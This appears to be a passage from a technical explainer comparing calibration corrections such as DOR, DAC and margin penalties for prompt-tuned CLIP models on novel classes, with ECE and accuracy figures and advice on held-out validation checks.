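DOR restores ten points of CoOp's accuracy on novel classes, which leaves the user fewer wrong labels to catch, a benefit that ECE doesn't show. The gain is so large partly because CoOp's accuracy started low in the DOR paper, well below the 68% to 69% in the 2026 papers. The margin and moment penalties raised accuracy by only one point, so most of their improvement in calibration must come from lower confidence.

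On novel classes, zero-shot CLIP has a higher average accuracy (74% to 75%) and a slightly lower ECE than CoOp with any of the corrections. Correcting CoOp therefore makes most sense when the same model must handle base and novel classes together. Some other learners beat zero-shot CLIP. For example, MaPLe with DOR has an accuracy of 75.89% and an ECE of 4.44%, compared with 74.32% and 4.61% for zero-shot CLIP in the same paper.

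The table's results on the four novel tissue types in PathMNIST show why the two kinds of improvement need separate checks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.71 | 15.27 |
| CoOp | 31.58 | 61.28 |
| CoOp with DOR | 35.68 | 14.99 |
| KgCoOp with DOR | 47.31 | 7.48 |
| CoPrompt with DOR | 50.27 | 7.57 |

DOR removed three-quarters of CoOp's ECE, mostly by lowering its confidence. The corrected model has almost the same ECE as zero-shot CLIP but is still 9 points less accurate, so the user would be better off using zero-shot CLIP. KgCoOp and CoPrompt with DOR have higher accuracy and lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP.

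### Where corrections do harm

Corrections help most when a learner is very overconfident, and they can harm one that is already well calibrated. Ahamed and colleagues found that DAC raised MMRL's ECE on novel classes from 3.72% to 4.95%. DAC doesn't change predictions, so it probably raised ECE by pushing confidence below accuracy. The margin and moment penalties raised MMRL's ECE more, to 6.10%, and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. The angular penalties lowered its ECE slightly, to 3.47%.

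A correction that lowers ECE on average can still raise it on some datasets. DAC raised CoCoOp's ECE on EuroSAT from 12.32% to 13.49%. DOR raised CoOp's ECE from 1.57% to 2.94% on OxfordPets, the one dataset where CoOp's higher confidence had probably been an improvement.

DOR can also worsen calibration on base classes. It raised ECE on these classes from 3.60% to 4.22% for CoCoOp and from 6.04% to 7.67% for DePT. But it lowered their ECE on novel classes by 2.1 and 7.1 points, respectively, which makes it worthwhile for most users who expect novel classes.

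Both 2026 papers report that their corrections cut CoOp's ECE on base classes from over 6% to about 2.9%. This improvement is doubtful because the starting figure is the unusually high base ECE discussed earlier.

Choosing a correction by ECE alone can also lead to a much less accurate classifier. With the margin and moment penalties, CoOp's ECE on EuroSAT's novel classes fell from 11.88% to 11.15%, but its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.7%. MaPLe's ECE on the same classes fell from 11.68% to 7.45%, but its accuracy fell by 8.3 points.

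### Checks to run afterwards

A user without images of the real novel classes can hold out some of the labelled classes instead. With 40 labelled classes, for example, the user could tune on 30, choose a correction using five others, and test it on the last five. Using the same five classes to choose and test the correction would make it look better than it is. The user can then tune the final model on all 40 classes, but can't test that model on novel classes without labelled images of them.

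The test should record accuracy and mean confidence separately, before and after the correction, on the same images. DAC and temperature scaling should leave every predicted label unchanged, so if accuracy changes, there is a mistake in the code or the results come from different models. Retraining can raise or lower accuracy, so the user should repeat the tuning with several seeds.

If confidence is still above accuracy after the correction, the correction was too weak. If confidence is now below accuracy, the correction was too strong, and a weaker one or none may be better. With 400 test images and an accuracy of around 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about two points. That is precise enough to confirm that a gap of 14 points has gone, but not to choose between two retrained models whose gaps differ by one point.

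Two comparisons can reveal harm that the corrected model's results on novel classes alone would not show. The first compares it with the uncorrected model on base classes, where retraining may have reduced accuracy or made the model underconfident. The second compares it with zero-shot CLIP on novel classes. If the corrected model is neither more accurate nor better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, the handwritten prompt is the better choice for those classes.

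Anyone who accepts labels above a confidence threshold should also count how many images from novel classes pass it and how many of those labels are wrong. A correction may lower the average gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the predictions near the threshold, as DAC did for CoOp on DTD between 60% and 70% confidence. The user should repeat this count whenever the candidate labels change.
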